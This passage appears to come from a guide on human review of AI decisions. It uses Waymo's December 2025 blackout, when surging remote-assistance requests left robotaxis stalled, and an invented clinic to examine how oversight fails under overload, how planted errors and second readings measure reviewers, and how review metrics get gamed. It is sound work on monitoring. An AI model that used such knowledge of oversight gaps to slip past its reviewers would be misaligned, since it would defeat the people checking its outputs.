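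Specialists at the referral clinic already get some practice from the random sample of patients they judge before seeing the AI's recommendation. The clinic should make sure each specialist gets some of these patients, and compare the specialists' first answers with confirmatory tests every few months. If those answers become less accurate while the patients stay much the same, the specialists may be losing skill.

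### When every case needs help at once

Human review can also fail when too many cases arrive at once, even if each reviewer does the job well. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They wait at the junction until someone answers.

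The cars handled most of the dark traffic lights successfully, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting and added to the traffic.

Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a timeline. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo says that not all of these stops involved dark traffic lights, and that the cars later continued by themselves after more than 96% of them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout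 timeline* (2026) reported that the company had at first refused to disclose the number, citing trade secrets.

Even a small share of failures had serious effects. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles in at least 63 instances and that at least three vehicles hindered emergency services, including an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes. SFCTA also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than vehicles. The backup channel, Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

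Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one worker for every 43 vehicles. Such a ratio can work well when cars need help at unrelated times, but a power cut makes many of them need help at once for the same reason. The average number of requests on ordinary days is a poor guide to how many workers a power cut would require.

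Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests for remote assistance. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's director of product management said the cars would no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights during such an outage, according to Frances Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

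This solution replaces many individual answers with one human decision about the whole area. It is easier to justify for Waymo than for a new disease, because Waymo's cars had already crossed thousands of intersections with dark traffic lights. Without such a track record, dropping the requests during a surge would remove human supervision just when conditions had changed.

In the invented clinic, escalating 20% of the 1,000 monthly cases uses the full budget of 200 reviews. If an outbreak among children raises the share to 35%, the clinic escalates 350 cases a month and leaves 150 unreviewed. If those cases wait in a queue, 450 patients will be waiting after three months, which is more than two months of work for the specialists. If the clinic also keeps 50 reviews a month for random checks, it leaves 200 escalated cases unreviewed each month instead of 150.

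Reviewing every case faster may not help. If specialists review 350 patients' cases in the time meant for 200, each case gets 57% of the usual time. If they normally catch 60% of errors and every case is equally likely to contain one, reviewing only 200 cases at the normal pace catches about 34% of all errors (0.6 × 200/350). Reviewing all 350 catches more only if specialists still catch over 34% of errors at the faster pace, and they may also change more correct answers to wrong ones.

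The clinic can notice the surge long before the end of the month. In a four-week month, it would expect about 50 escalations a week, and normal variation would rarely take that above 65. A week with 88 should trigger a prepared plan. One specialist might examine several of the children together to find what they have in common, then set a temporary rule for the rest. The clinic could also accept fewer patients and return the others to their own doctors. It would need the same option if a serious error required it to restore full review.

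### Planting known errors

The clinic can test whether reviewers catch errors by putting cases with known errors into the normal queue and recording how many the reviewers correct. Waiting for real errors would be slower, especially if the AI makes few. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or more training.

Yin and colleagues describe two ways to plant errors. One is to alter a correct output, for example by changing a recommendation from "refer" to "do not refer". This is easy to do at any time, but an artificial error may look different from the AI's natural mistakes. The other is to reuse real mistakes that people corrected earlier. These are more realistic, but a new task has no collection of past mistakes, so the clinic would have to begin with altered outputs and add real errors as its specialists find them.

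Reviewers should not be able to recognise a planted error without checking the answer. They should still know that the clinic plants errors, because secret tests could damage trust when staff find out. To protect patients, the clinic should plant the errors in copies of finished cases, and software should prevent any planted recommendation from taking effect. This method tests only reviews based on records, since a specialist can't examine a patient who has already left.

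With a new disease, the clinic also has to know that the planted answer is wrong. It can plant a summary that omits a fever recorded in the doctor's notes, or reverse a recommendation that a confirmatory test supported. But it can't plant errors about signs that nobody yet knows how to interpret. Catching planted errors shows mainly that reviewers are paying attention. To measure whether they understand the disease, the clinic has to compare their answers with later test results.

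### What 12 out of 20 shows

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors. The measured catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 36% would catch 12 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and reviewers with a true rate of 81% would catch 12 or fewer about as rarely.

Because of this uncertainty, if the AI is wrong about 60 of the 200 patients the specialists review, they could be missing anywhere from about 11 to 38 errors. The probability of error needed to justify a review is 3.3% if specialists catch 60% of errors, but it could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 5.6%.

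| Planted errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |

Planting ten errors a month would use 5% of the review budget, but it would take ten months to reach 100, and the catch rate could change in that time. A small test can still reveal a large drop. Reviewers who usually catch 60% of errors would miss eight or more out of ten by chance only about 1% of the time. But a fall from catching 12 out of 20 to catching 8 out of 20 could easily be chance.

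The interval also applies to real errors only if the planted ones resemble them. If the reviewers caught all 12 wrong laboratory values and missed all eight omitted symptoms, the overall catch rate of 60% describes neither kind of error. The clinic should then change how reviewers check symptoms, for example by having them read the original notes before the AI's summary.

### Second readings, overrides and time

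A blind second reading can find natural errors that the first reviewer missed. A second specialist examines a random sample of the same cases without knowing what the AI or the first specialist decided. Suppose both specialists read the same 100 cases, and later tests confirm that the first found 20 of the AI's errors, the second found 15, and 12 of these were found by both. The first specialist caught 12 of the second's 15, which suggests a catch rate of 80%, and the second caught 12 of the first's 20, which suggests a rate of 60%.

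From the same figures, we can estimate that there were about 25 errors in total (20 × 15 / 12). The two specialists found 23 different errors between them, so they probably both missed about two. This estimate assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If they tend to miss the same errors, they will look better than they are. Confirmatory tests on some of the cases that nobody questioned can reveal such shared misses.

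The share of overrides that were correct shows whether reviewers overturn correct answers, but it must be read alongside the catch rate. Suppose three reviewers each see 200 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Catch rate | Net reduction in errors | Average time per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 (100%) | 12.5% | 5 | 3 minutes |
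| Second | 60 | 30 (50%) | 75% | 0 | 11 minutes |
| Third | 36 | 30 (83%) | 75% | 24 | 10 minutes |

The first reviewer's overrides are all correct, but they miss 35 errors. The second catches six times as many errors as the first, but introduces just as many by overriding right answers. Only the third makes much difference, and neither the share of correct overrides nor the catch rate would show that alone.

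Time per review is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread. A fall from ten minutes to four may mean that a specialist has become more skilled or has stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the cases become more complex. They also propose recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. In the clinic, a specialist who used to order an extra test for one patient in five but now orders none may need a lighter workload, even if every review still takes ten minutes.

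These measurements are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may change their behaviour to satisfy them. A specialist who has to spend at least eight minutes on each patient can leave the file open while doing something else. The clinic can make this less tempting by keeping the results out of pay and promotion decisions, but that rules out the bonuses that Yin and colleagues recommend. It would have to decide whether its reviewers are more likely to lose interest without a bonus or to put the bonus ahead of the patient.
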